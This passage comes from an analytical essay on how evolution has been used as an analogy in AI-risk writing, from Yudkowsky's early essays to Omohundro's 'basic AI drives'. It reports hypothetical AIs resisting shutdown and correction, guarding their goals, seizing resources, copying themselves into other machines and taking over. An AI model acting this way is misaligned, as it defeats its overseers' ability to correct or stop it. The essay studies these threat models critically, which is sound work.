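The fitness estimate also leaves out help to relatives, which inclusive fitness counts. *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* reports that men with a son who became a monk had more grandchildren than other men with the same number of children. In a subsample of 236 men with at least two sons, the estimate is about 14 percent more, though the uncertainty runs from 14 percent fewer to 51 percent more. So celibacy may sometimes benefit the family, even though it looks like a sacrifice of fitness.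 Help to relatives seems unlikely to make small families fitness-maximising in general, because the siblings of people with few children mostly have few children too.

### Populations without modern contraception

People without modern contraception may have come closer to maximising their fitness. Kaplan and colleagues argue that nearly all wealth among hunter-gatherers is food energy stored in their own bodies. A woman's fertility depends on her nutrition and on how long she breastfeeds, so extra food leads to more births without anyone planning it. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes how !Kung mothers in the Kalahari also respond to danger, carrying their children for longer where there are many predators, which postpones the next conception.

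In these conditions, having as many births as possible may not be best. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and the children's later success, which is missing from the Swedish data. Goodman and colleagues say there is some evidence that fertility in traditional societies comes close to a local optimum, but also cite a study that disputes this.

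Wanting status also seems to have increased fitness more in such societies. Turke and Betzig (1985) found that the 446 residents of the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk sought wealth and high position whenever they could. Across a range of pre-industrial societies, successful men have had more children.

Still, the shortfall may be much older than the contraceptive pill. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) discuss herders, among whom a man needs livestock to marry and can also leave it to his children. Men appear to marry fewer wives than they could afford so that each child inherits more. Kaplan and Lancaster call the evidence only suggestive, but if it holds up, then once there was wealth to inherit, people began to have fewer descendants than they could have had.

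### What changed

The most familiar explanation for the modern shortfall is contraception, which separates sex from reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this among several competing evolutionary hypotheses. Contraception cannot be the full explanation, because birth rates began to fall decades before the pill, around the start of the nineteenth century in France and between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America.

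Kaplan and colleagues put more weight on money and schooling. They propose that selection gave people a psychology for gathering resources and investing in their children's skills. Among foragers, surplus food also raised fertility. Money has no such effect on the body, so a couple's wealth doesn't necessarily lead to more children. Meanwhile, wages came to depend on education, and falling child mortality meant that parents could expect to pay for each child until adulthood. The same psychology then led parents to choose fewer children and spend more on each. Long education also delays the first birth, so some couples can no longer have as many children as they wanted.

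On this account, people's wants stayed much the same while their surroundings changed, which fits claim 4. This is also relevant to the part of claim 4 about growing capability, because people built the schools and labour markets themselves. But Kaplan and colleagues admit that their analyses are not definitive tests, and that they ran some of them before forming the hypotheses.

Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports a global rate of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026), about 68 percent of people now live in countries where the rate is below 2.1, the usual figure for a stable population.

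The UN puts global fertility in 2026 at 2.23 births per woman. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate, from August 2026, of at most 2.19, against a global replacement rate that they put at about 2.20. They accept that this gap is within measurement error. Fertility is more clearly below replacement in some middle-income countries. In 2025 Mexico had 1.51 births per woman, Colombia 1.01 and Thailand 0.87. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the one before.

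These averages alone do not show that anyone could have left more descendants. Nor does the size of the human population, which some later writers count as evolutionary success, show that people maximise fitness. Testing either claim requires studies that compare people within a population, as the Swedish one does.

### Aims, outcomes and wants

The statement that people do not consciously aim at fitness is the best supported of the three, though little of its support comes from fertility statistics. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before Hamilton. People could still have aimed at something close to it, such as having as many descendants as possible, and a few may have. But modern parents who plan their families often settle on about two children, and those who want a good education for each child do not want it as a means to more grandchildren.

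The evidence that behaviour falls short of the optimum is strong for modern low-fertility populations and much weaker for earlier ones. How far short it falls is unknown. In the Swedish data, fitness rises in a straight line with the number of children, so the data don't show what number is best. Fitness might begin to fall in families much larger than any in the sample.

The claim that people's wants still track fitness has moderate support. The Swedish cohort averaged 1.7 children overall and 2.3 among those who had any, which implies that about three-quarters became parents. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many people in low-fertility societies have fewer children than they want, so the number of births understates how much people want children. Parents also care a great deal about whether their children survive and do well. The desire for status tracks fitness less closely, because the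 effort to give children a good position now tends to reduce the number of descendants.

Vining's problem is also some evidence for claim 2, that it is hard to predict what a mind produced by selection will want. Sociobiologists knew what selection favours, and the postulate they drew from it led them to expect, wrongly, that prosperous people would have more children. Kaplan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the error, but they worked it out after birth rates had fallen.

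## Evolution in the first writing on AI risk, 2001 to 2008

When Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about AI risk, he used evolution to correct the expectation that an intelligent machine would want what people want.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes how one might build a "Friendly AI", one that reliably benefits people. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published this near-book-length work. Yudkowsky envisioned programmers designing the AI's goals deliberately, and said he didn't plan to evolve the AI. In science fiction, intelligent machines often resent their masters and eventually rebel. Yudkowsky thought these stories trained people to worry about the wrong things, because they gave machines motives that evolution had produced in humans.

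### Human motives as products of selection

His longest example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched makes a fist before thinking about it. A young AI might only conclude that it should not stand there next time. If it knew that people usually act for reasons, it might ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Hitting back would be hard for it to invent, because it would have to realise that the attacker meant harm, that the target was the AI as a whole rather than, say, its memory, and that a return punch could make people less likely to punch it again.

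People don't have to reason their way to retaliation, because selection gave them an instinct for it. Our ancestors were retaliating long before they could reason abstractly, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, genes never store abstract knowledge. Neurons are also slow, at about 200 signals a second, so a quick response has to be ready in advance. An AI that takes two billion steps a second could work through the case for retaliating each time. A built-in reflex would save perhaps 1 percent of that time, but the AI would then retaliate even when doing so defeated its other goals.

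Yudkowsky also traced selfishness to evolution. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved goals centre on whoever has them. A designed mind, he argued, would not care about itself unless someone added that goal: "an observer-centered goal system is something that's added, not something that's taken away". In his example, if you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it.

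Self-serving beliefs need a more elaborate explanation. Suppose four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe whose members are good at spotting lies. One admits to wanting the perks, and another promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third lies that she will do far better than the others, and the fourth mistakenly believes that he will. The fourth wins the most support, because he can make the grandest promise without lying. Selection can therefore favour people who honestly overrate themselves. To evolve the same habit, an AI would need competitors, opportunities to lie, and something like a face that gives away what it believes.

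In each case, the trait is a complex adaptation that natural selection built in response to a particular pressure, and such adaptations do not appear in a program by accident. I think this is a good argument about programs that people write by hand. It is weaker for today's neural networks, many of which learn from human writing and could pick up patterns of retaliation and self-regard by imitation, without having evolved under tribal politics.

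An AI can also behave in ways that look selfish as a means to another goal. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on good terms with people who could hurt it, and that a Friendly AI has a reason to keep its own parts working. He argued that the AI would drop such behaviour when it conflicted with the goal it served, but this is reassuring only if the AI has the right goal.

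Yudkowsky concluded that a designed AI would have no selfish core for its builders to restrain or bargain with. He urged programmers to drop the "adversarial attitude" and create a mind that wants what they want, with Friendliness as its top goal and every other goal derived from it. He saw no advantage in making an AI's friendliness depend on good treatment, since this would be no easier to build and would add risk. He also opposed giving an AI an instinct for selfishness, because an AI that ultimately valued only itself would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the other instincts that limit selfishness in humans.

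Yudkowsky didn't think that the absence of human vices made AI safe. In his example, an AI whose only goal was traffic flow might run over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, simply because it didn't recognize this as bad. The philosopher Boudry (2025) gives a recent version of Yudkowsky's argument about evolution in *The Selfish Machine*. He writes that the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example would be dangerous without being selfish.

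### How near the 2001 argument came to the later analogy

Yudkowsky already had the biological half of the evolution analogy. He quoted Tooby and Cosmides on adaptation-executers and illustrated this with an imaginary adding machine that prospers when it reaches the number 67. Its ancestors acquired separate reflexes for adding 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and so on. Someone who thought the machine was aiming at 67 would be astonished to see it add 8 to 61. If 68 became the best number, the reflexes would have to change one by one over many generations. A general subtraction mechanism would need only one mutation to make the same change, but natural selection cannot favor a mechanism because it will be useful later.

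His similar observation about friendship is claim 1 applied to people. Selection favoured loyal friends because loyalty was advantageous, but its pragmatic "motives" are "nowhere represented in our cognition", so people can be true and honest friends.

In his case against anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to things that aren't human), he did not infer that an AI would depart from its makers' aims in the same way. He considered an AI that people evolve by selecting for success on test problems, and that at first solves problems because this helps people. If its goals could mutate and selection favoured efficiency, he thought it would probably end up wanting to solve the problem in front of it for its own sake, because this takes fewer steps of reasoning. It would have drifted away from its makers' wish to help people and towards what they had selected for.

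According to the later argument, this AI could equally end up wanting something that merely accompanies solutions, just as the invented creature wanted sweetness. But an AI working on a problem already represents the problem, whereas the creature had no concept of reproduction to aim for.

### Why people misjudge other minds

Over the next few years Yudkowsky's use of evolution changed. Yudkowsky (2002) placed his theory of general intelligence within Tooby and Cosmides's account of the mind. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that at the time he thought he was against human-like AI but was still looking to the brain for inspiration. His thinking changed when he grasped the general idea of an *optimisation process*, which he defined as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. Natural selection and an intelligent designer are both examples.

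The idea is central to Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter opens with an evolutionary explanation of why people imagine AIs as human.

Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only one individual in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten, so the adaptation will rarely work. Selection can therefore build complex machinery only from parts that nearly everyone already has. Yudkowsky concluded, following Tooby and Cosmides, that all humans share the same basic mental machinery. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was also human, so they could predict other people by imagining themselves in those people's place. People still do this automatically, even with a machine that works quite differently, so on this account anthropomorphism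 is an adaptation used outside the conditions that shaped it.

Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role and made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. The experiment supports the claim that people anthropomorphise even when doing so contradicts their stated beliefs, but it does not test the evolutionary explanation.

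In a draft of August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) also used the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. He imagined the illustrator arguing that an advanced alien would discover that human skin is nicer than exoskeleton and re-engineer itself to prefer it. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want the change. The same reply applies to anyone who expects an AI to adopt human values as soon as it's clever enough.

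He then described a map of possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, and two AI designs could have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Natural selection isn't a mind, but it belongs to a larger space of optimisation processes that includes minds. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* puts it at the bottom of that space, below even humans. The map is a useful corrective, but we can't infer from the number of possible minds which ones people are likely to build.

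### The tank classifier

The 2008 chapter doesn't cite people's departure from what selection favoured as evidence about AI either. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion through a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using fifty photographs with tanks and fifty without. The network correctly classified another hundred it had not seen, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

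Yudkowsky warned that the tank story may be apocryphal, but added that such failures are a real concern when people build and test neural networks. He applied the story to Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness and then base their values on this recognition. Such an AI might please people while it was weak and later, with enough power, fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This is claim 4, with a proxy and a distribution shift, but its evidence comes from machine learning. Hibbard replied that the tank story doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. In his design, people's expressions of agreement would go on training the machine to recognise happiness. Yudkowsky worried that an AI smarter than its programmers could resist correction.

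Yudkowsky came closest to the later analogy in a comment on evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. He wrote that it yields code that usually does what you ask under the conditions you tested, but "may also do something else on the side". Adding people as a biological example would turn this into the evolution analogy. He discussed human wants much more in his 2007 essays, which he wrote after the draft.

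### Slow selection and sudden capability

Yudkowsky also used evolution to argue that an AI's abilities could jump suddenly, even if its programmers improved it at a steady rate. Selection acted on hominids fairly steadily for millions of years, and their brains grew gradually. Humans now have about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex. Then, a few tens of thousands of years ago, hominid intelligence crossed some threshold, and in a very short time by evolutionary standards people went from living in caves to building skyscrapers.

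An AI might then improve itself, which he thought would make a jump more likely. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material slowly, and once each fission caused 1.0006 further fissions on average, the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. Similarly, a small gain in an AI's ability to improve itself could be enough to make its improvements build on one another instead of petering out.

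The hominid case is suggestive, but it is only one example. Yudkowsky himself observed that human brains have changed little in 10,000 years. Most of the progress from caves to skyscrapers must therefore have come from accumulating knowledge, though a certain kind of brain may have been necessary to start.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a small project could get so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky, most of which dates from late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart also hoped that better tools would help his team make still better ones, but he lost most of his funding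 in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the approach failed because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. He asked why a single AI or a small team of AIs would not face the same limit.

Yudkowsky asked in return how Engelbart differed from the two occasions in history when a "world takeover" had succeeded, the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. He did not count farming or industry. He thought brains had succeeded because their advantages accumulated and their output fed quickly into further improvement.

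Hanson agreed that humans displaced chimpanzees and that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. But he put them in the same series as farming and industry, whose benefits were much less concentrated. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, and thought this was a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky replied that farming was too low a standard. Their disagreement was about which past event AI would resemble, and it cannot be settled from the history of brains.

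We can't infer from this argument what a powerful AI would want. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind stronger than all others could still be friendly. A sudden jump in capability matters to the evolution analogy through claim 4, because it would leave people little time to notice and correct a wrong goal. Nate Soares later joined the two ideas in his prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not.

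### Whether the uses are compatible

The warning against anthropomorphism is compatible with the later analogy to evolution, though the warning stresses how AIs differ from evolved creatures and the analogy needs a likeness in how the two come about. The warning is about what a mind wants. Human resentment, for example, came from a history of tribal politics that an AI doesn't share. The analogy is about how a mind's wants relate to what the process that produced it selected for. One can believe both that training, like selection, will produce wants other than the intended ones and that these wants will be nothing like ours. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, combines the two views by describing an AI that does not hate people or misunderstand its instructions, but takes strange actions as a complex consequence of its training.

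Still, anyone who holds both views has to be careful about which differences count. In 2001, Yudkowsky told people who expected an evolved AI to be selfish that natural selection differs greatly from directed selection, because it lacks foresight and tests whole organisms, whereas developers can test one component at a time. Those differences still apply when someone cites natural selection as a reason to expect training to go wrong. Perhaps the best answer is that selfishness requires a particular selection pressure, which may be absent. Claim 1 does not require one, since it is enough that different goals score equally well, as in the invented example.

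The wide range of possible minds gives some support to claim 2, that an AI's wants are hard to predict, at least for someone who knows little about how it works, but it does not support claim 3. Human wants are many and irregular, but expecting the same of an AI's wants for that reason looks a lot like the anthropomorphism Yudkowsky warned against. A defender of claim 3 needs a reason that applies to AI training itself.

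## Why human values are complex: the account of 2007 to 2012

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published two short essays on why people want so many different things. They offered a mechanism for the human case of claim 3, that a mind shaped by selection will have many irregular wants. He and others then argued that nobody could write human values down as a short formula, and that an AI lacking even one of these values might create a worthless future.

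### A taste bud's cause, shape and consequence

Yudkowsky took the title and thesis of *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* from Tooby and Cosmides. He begins by distinguishing several things that people confuse when they talk about a tool's purpose. A designer makes a screwdriver because they imagine it turning screws, but that thought stays in the designer's head. A Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. A murderer can buy it as a weapon, and a child who finds it later can use it as a chisel.

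Taste buds exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar and reproduced. A taste bud itself is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, which makes an animal repeat whatever led to a reward. The taste bud therefore affects eating only indirectly, by making the animal want more food like the food it just ate.

The taste bud's consequence depends on the surroundings. Yudkowsky writes that in a rich country it can lead to a desire for chocolate, a plan to get some, weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children. This reverses the pattern that produced the taste bud, and overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have had much effect. Only the shape is present in the living person, so the consequence can stop matching the cause without any change in the taste bud.

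He also rejects a compromise, that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes among hunter-gatherers. People don't ask themselves what would have helped their ancestors, and they want things, such as chocolate, that their ancestors didn't have.

Yudkowsky exaggerates when he writes that nobody who deliberately aimed at inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. One cookie makes no noticeable difference to anyone's number of descendants, and he offers no data to show that eating chocolate leads to having fewer children. The Swedish birth records are much better evidence that people don't maximise their fitness. But his distinction between shape and consequence doesn't depend on the cookie example.

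### How one criterion became many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. Such creatures would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

Yudkowsky argues that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle. People sometimes object that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. He replies that it will eat if it values reproduction and knows that starving prevents it. Similarly, it doesn't need a drive to be curious if it knows that exploring without a specific reason is often useful.

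However, selection had no way to install the goal of inclusive fitness. No human had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a subtler concept. Even a creature that understood it would do badly without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success, such as the benefits of trading favours. Biologists have worked out much of this knowledge only recently. Selection would have had to build in both the concept and a library of strategies.

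Long before any animal could reason as humans do, natural selection produced animals that learn from rewards. An animal can't foresee that the sugar in an apple eaten in autumn will become fat that keeps it alive until it mates in spring. But the apple tastes good now, so the animal learns how to get more apples. The reward comes soon after the behaviour and was reliably, though distantly, linked to reproduction. Animals evolved many such rewards, including ones for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and having sex.

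When hominids began to reason about the consequences of their actions, they reasoned about how to get what their brains already rewarded. This required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing those rewards with one goal. A human engineer who had just invented a reasoning creature could have replaced the old rewards with the facts they implied, such as that fatty food usually aids reproduction, and let the creature work out the rest. Selection modifies what already exists and can't redesign a brain all at once, so people ended up planning how to get calories and sex without thinking about fitness. In Yudkowsky's words, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire."

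He gives two reasons why no pure fitness-seeker evolved. The main one is that evolution is stupid, meaning it cannot carry out a redesign that would be obvious to a human programmer. The other is that early brains were not general enough to use anything but short-term desires. By the time brains could have pursued a distant goal, the rewards were already in place.

Both reasons depend on timing. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximisers, as happens to an alien species in Niven and Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. His account explains why a species that has only recently begun to reason wants many things, but it doesn't imply that selection always has this result. This doesn't affect claim 1. Anyone who uses the account to predict what an AI will want also has to argue that the AI's wants form in a similar order, with simple rewards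 first and reasoning later.

Yudkowsky thought the splintering was good, though he acknowledged that this was a human's judgment. He asked whether we would prefer to fill billions of galaxies with efficient replicators. *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008) adds that a single gesture of mercy is enough to make someone nicer than natural selection, which leaves elephants to starve when their teeth run out. He accepted that selection had also produced the tastes behind this judgment. An AI whose goals had splintered away from its makers' intentions could likewise approve of the result by its own standards, so its approval would not reassure its makers much.

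### Does an evolved origin prove that values are complex?

The account explains why people would have many wants, but it doesn't prove that they do. Evolution alone isn't enough to produce complex values, since bacteria also evolved and nobody thinks they have them. In Yudkowsky's account, the complexity comes from a particular history in which many separate problems each led to a separate reward. Finding out how many rewards there were, and how many remain distinct in modern humans, requires studying people.

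Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* raises a related problem. One speaker explains a mother's love by the genes she shares with her children, and friendship by the value of having allies. Asked about Gandhi, he cites people's ability to argue about what should be done and their built-in intuitions about fairness, duty and pain. The other speaker replies that this sounds as if it could explain any possible human behaviour. The first answers, correctly, that Gandhi's conduct must have had some lawful cause. But an explanation that fits almost any set of values gives us little evidence about how many values there are.

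Complicated behaviour doesn't show that values are complex, since a simple goal like winning at Go can lead to extraordinarily intricate play. The better evidence is that people seem to want several different things for their own sake. In *Complexity of value*, a later article, Yudkowsky relies on a list of such things by the philosopher William Frankena. The items don't seem to reduce to one another, even though people often pursue several of them at once. Yudkowsky claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code. He admits that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what we mean by value, for instance whatever people would endorse after reflection.

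### The search for a short formula

The page of code is a reference to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The complexity of a million coin tosses is almost certainly high, since no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them.

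The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that a random AI is very unlikely to maximise human values. If it took 1,000 binary digits to specify those values, and coin tosses chose the AI's goal, the chance of getting every digit right would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. But developers don't choose goals by tossing coins, and the calculation doesn't show how close they could get by trying.

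Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) for the institute Yudkowsky had helped to build. They argue mostly from moral philosophy and psychology. In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce these principles literally throughout the universe and never revise them.

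An AI told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. One told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires may find it easier to rewire people so that all they want is to lie on the ground. A rule against harming people requires a definition of "harm", and defining it as pain leads back to similar problems.

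The genie is a good test of any particular theory. Most people are repelled by the universe of tiny happy minds, which gives us reason to think that we value more than pleasure. But the test can't rule out a short formula that nobody has thought of yet, and Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge they haven't shown that every moral theory would fail.

They also argue that people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, men looked at pictures of two women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other picture, then asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch. Some praised the woman's smile when the face they had chosen was solemn.

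This shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but a simple want could be hidden from them as easily as a complex one. Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from brain research is more relevant to complexity. The brain appears to combine at least two ways of assigning value. In the "model-free" way, an action that led to a reward becomes more likely, as with a habit. In the "model-based" way, the brain represents a desired state and plans how to reach it. The value a person assigns to an object can also combine the values of many of its properties, and it can depend on whether the person thinks they own it.

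However, the same research suggests that many wants could have a simple source. Reinforcement learning adjusts both kinds of valuation, so a few learning rules might produce many wants from one person's experience. Yudkowsky's own examples fit this quite well. He includes the music of Bach on a CD among our desires, though no hunter-gatherer ever heard it. He also writes that genes supply a reward for fatty food, and the animal learns which prey is tastiest. The "thousand shards" could come from a much smaller number of inborn rewards.

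If the learning rules that produce human values work only in someone who grows up among people, a full description of how those values form has to include a good deal about those people, and it may not be short. But a short recipe for growing human values could still exist even if every list of them is very long. Some later writers argue that human values form robustly through learning within a lifetime.

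A critic of Yudkowsky made a related objection using Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its utility function had 8,000 parts, but someone who lost them all could design a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. The critic thought that human values were implementation details too, and that nobody needed to preserve them. Another reader replied by imagining a Deep Blue that drew joy from those 8,000 parts whether or not it won. That machine would have no reason to care that its programmers had wanted it to win. The reader was applying the idea of an adaptation-executer, and seems right about what people care about. Knowing what selection favoured would not help anyone recover friendship or music if those were lost.

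Muehlhauser and Helm thought that our values might become simpler if we reflected on them. They asked whether someone free to choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. They also suggested that the model-based system may contain a consistent utility function that habit and other "blind" processes obscure. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed programming an AI to pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. If the target is what people would want after reflection, we can infer less about its complexity from the evolutionary account, which explains only the wants that people start with.

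### From complexity to fragility

Yudkowsky also argues, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has reliably inherited human values in detail. He would welcome a future that didn't look human, such as a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks one would come about only if something valued it enough to create it.

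Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the events those feelings are about, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some possible blows would do this.

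These examples make fragility plausible for a few values, but complexity does not imply fragility. Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods, and the value of each good is the square root of the resources it receives. If total value is the sum of these values, an equal split gives 10 × √10, or about 31.6. Ignoring one good and splitting the resources equally among the other nine gives 9 × √(100/9) = 30, which is only about 5 percent less. If total value is the product instead, ignoring one good reduces it to zero. Both cases have ten goods, so the difference comes from how their values combine. A simple system with only two goods would also be completely fragile if their values multiplied.

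Yudkowsky's three examples do look like multiplication, since endless repetition could spoil any experience, however good. But earlier the same month, he had suggested something more hopeful in *In Praise of Boredom*. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, while calling such a list "a fool's errand". He thought that without any one of them, we would lose most of the future's expected value, but that if an alien species evolved only these three, we might want to be its friends. In that case a good future might need only a few things from the long list, though each could itself be complicated. For example, he pointed out that we wouldn't want to be bored with breathing.

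Yudkowsky thought that most intelligent minds would not get bored as humans do. They would try new things because doing so is useful, but only as much as their goals required. Suppose someone who cares only about the quality of the food has 1,000 dinners to eat and ten restaurants to choose from. They could try each restaurant five times and then eat the remaining 950 dinners at the best one. A human would probably want a change. Yudkowsky attributed this desire to natural selection, which made people want for its own sake something that had been useful for reproduction. He saw no reason to expect a mind with a different origin to share the desire.

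Yudkowsky presented his position to AI researchers at a conference in 2011. The title of his paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, is its thesis, and the proceedings include a six-page version called *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). When the longer paper appeared online, one reader objected that an efficient optimiser does get bored while most of the possibilities are still unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that an optimiser gets hungry if it needs to eat to live. The second reader had a point, because this sort of boredom ends when the search does, though with a hard enough goal the search could last a very long time.

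The title's claim is also open to question. A simple goal can refer to complicated values without listing them, as "do what people would want after reflection" does. An AI would still have to work out what that meant, and its programmers would have to specify "people" and "reflection" correctly. But their specification might be much simpler than the values it refers to.

Fragility also depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake. Yudkowsky argued that once the missing value was gone, no agent would be left that wanted to restore it. This argument is convincing if one mind controls the future. If people can still change the AI, or if other powerful agents limit what it can do, the omission may be repairable. One reader agreed that a slightly wrong goal, pursued relentlessly, would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming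 advantage. Hanson and Yudkowsky had just spent months debating how likely that was.

### Hanson's doubt

Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had read and considered all of his posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. The worry is reasonable because natural selection had no values and still produced beings with human ones, so it isn't obvious that every other process would produce something worthless.

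Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, where he calls the origin of love a "moral miracle", meaning that it is astonishing only by the standards of the morality that evolution produced. We marvel at the coincidence that our history led to the things we value, but any mind that valued its own values could do the same. Another reader argued that a species was unlikely to evolve exactly our values, but that we should expect any species to like whatever values it has.

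This is a good answer to the question about luck, but it leaves open how different the values of other minds would be. Many social species might come to value something like friendship because they faced similar problems, or only a few might. Yudkowsky's remark about alien friends allows for some overlap. How much an AI's values would differ from ours depends on how its goals arise, which we can't learn from the fact that humans approve of their own.

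In most of these arguments, the dangerous AI has a very simple goal. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine that always chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. He used evolution to explain why human values are complicated and why such a machine would not share them. He did not argue that the machine's own goals would be many and irregular. The essays therefore support claim 3 for humans but give little reason to extend it to AI systems.

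## Evolution beside the programmed utility function, 2007 to 2015

The best-known arguments for AI risk between 2007 and 2015 start with an agent that already has a goal, such as the paperclip machine, and work out what a very capable agent would do to achieve it. This reasoning works in much the same way wherever the goal came from, so the people who made it had little need to bring up evolution. A few passages from the same years do discuss selecting or training an AI's goals, and some use people as the example.

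### What an agent does with a given goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he explains this with a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a capable one will try to stop people from switching it off. It will also take others' resources and break into other machines to copy itself, even though nobody programmed it to do these things. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless something counteracts them.

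One drive is to protect the goal itself. A chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software has good reason to improve it. But the robot judges each change by how much chess will result, and a change that made it prefer draughts would lead to less. It therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is, represent that goal as a utility function and guard it.

Omohundro also expected such a system to get rid of inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, having spent three dollars.

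Omohundro argued in his talk that competing species exploit one another's irrational behaviour, so natural selection tends to remove it. But selection can only act on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas an AI examining its own design could look for all its weaknesses. Omohundro described selection as making animals more consistent, while Yudkowsky described it as giving them a thousand separate desires. Both could be right, since an animal can want many things and still be consistent.

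Omohundro meant his argument to cover every kind of AI, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection. He allowed that builders may at first encode a system's goals implicitly, "buried" in an algorithm, which is quite close to the situation with a trained network. But he raised this to explain why the system would clarify its goals, and did not ask whether the buried goal would be the one its builders had in mind. His argument also doesn't depend on anything having evolved. In a later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that it is easy to see why evolution rewards reproduction, but that the drives also apply to committees and companies.

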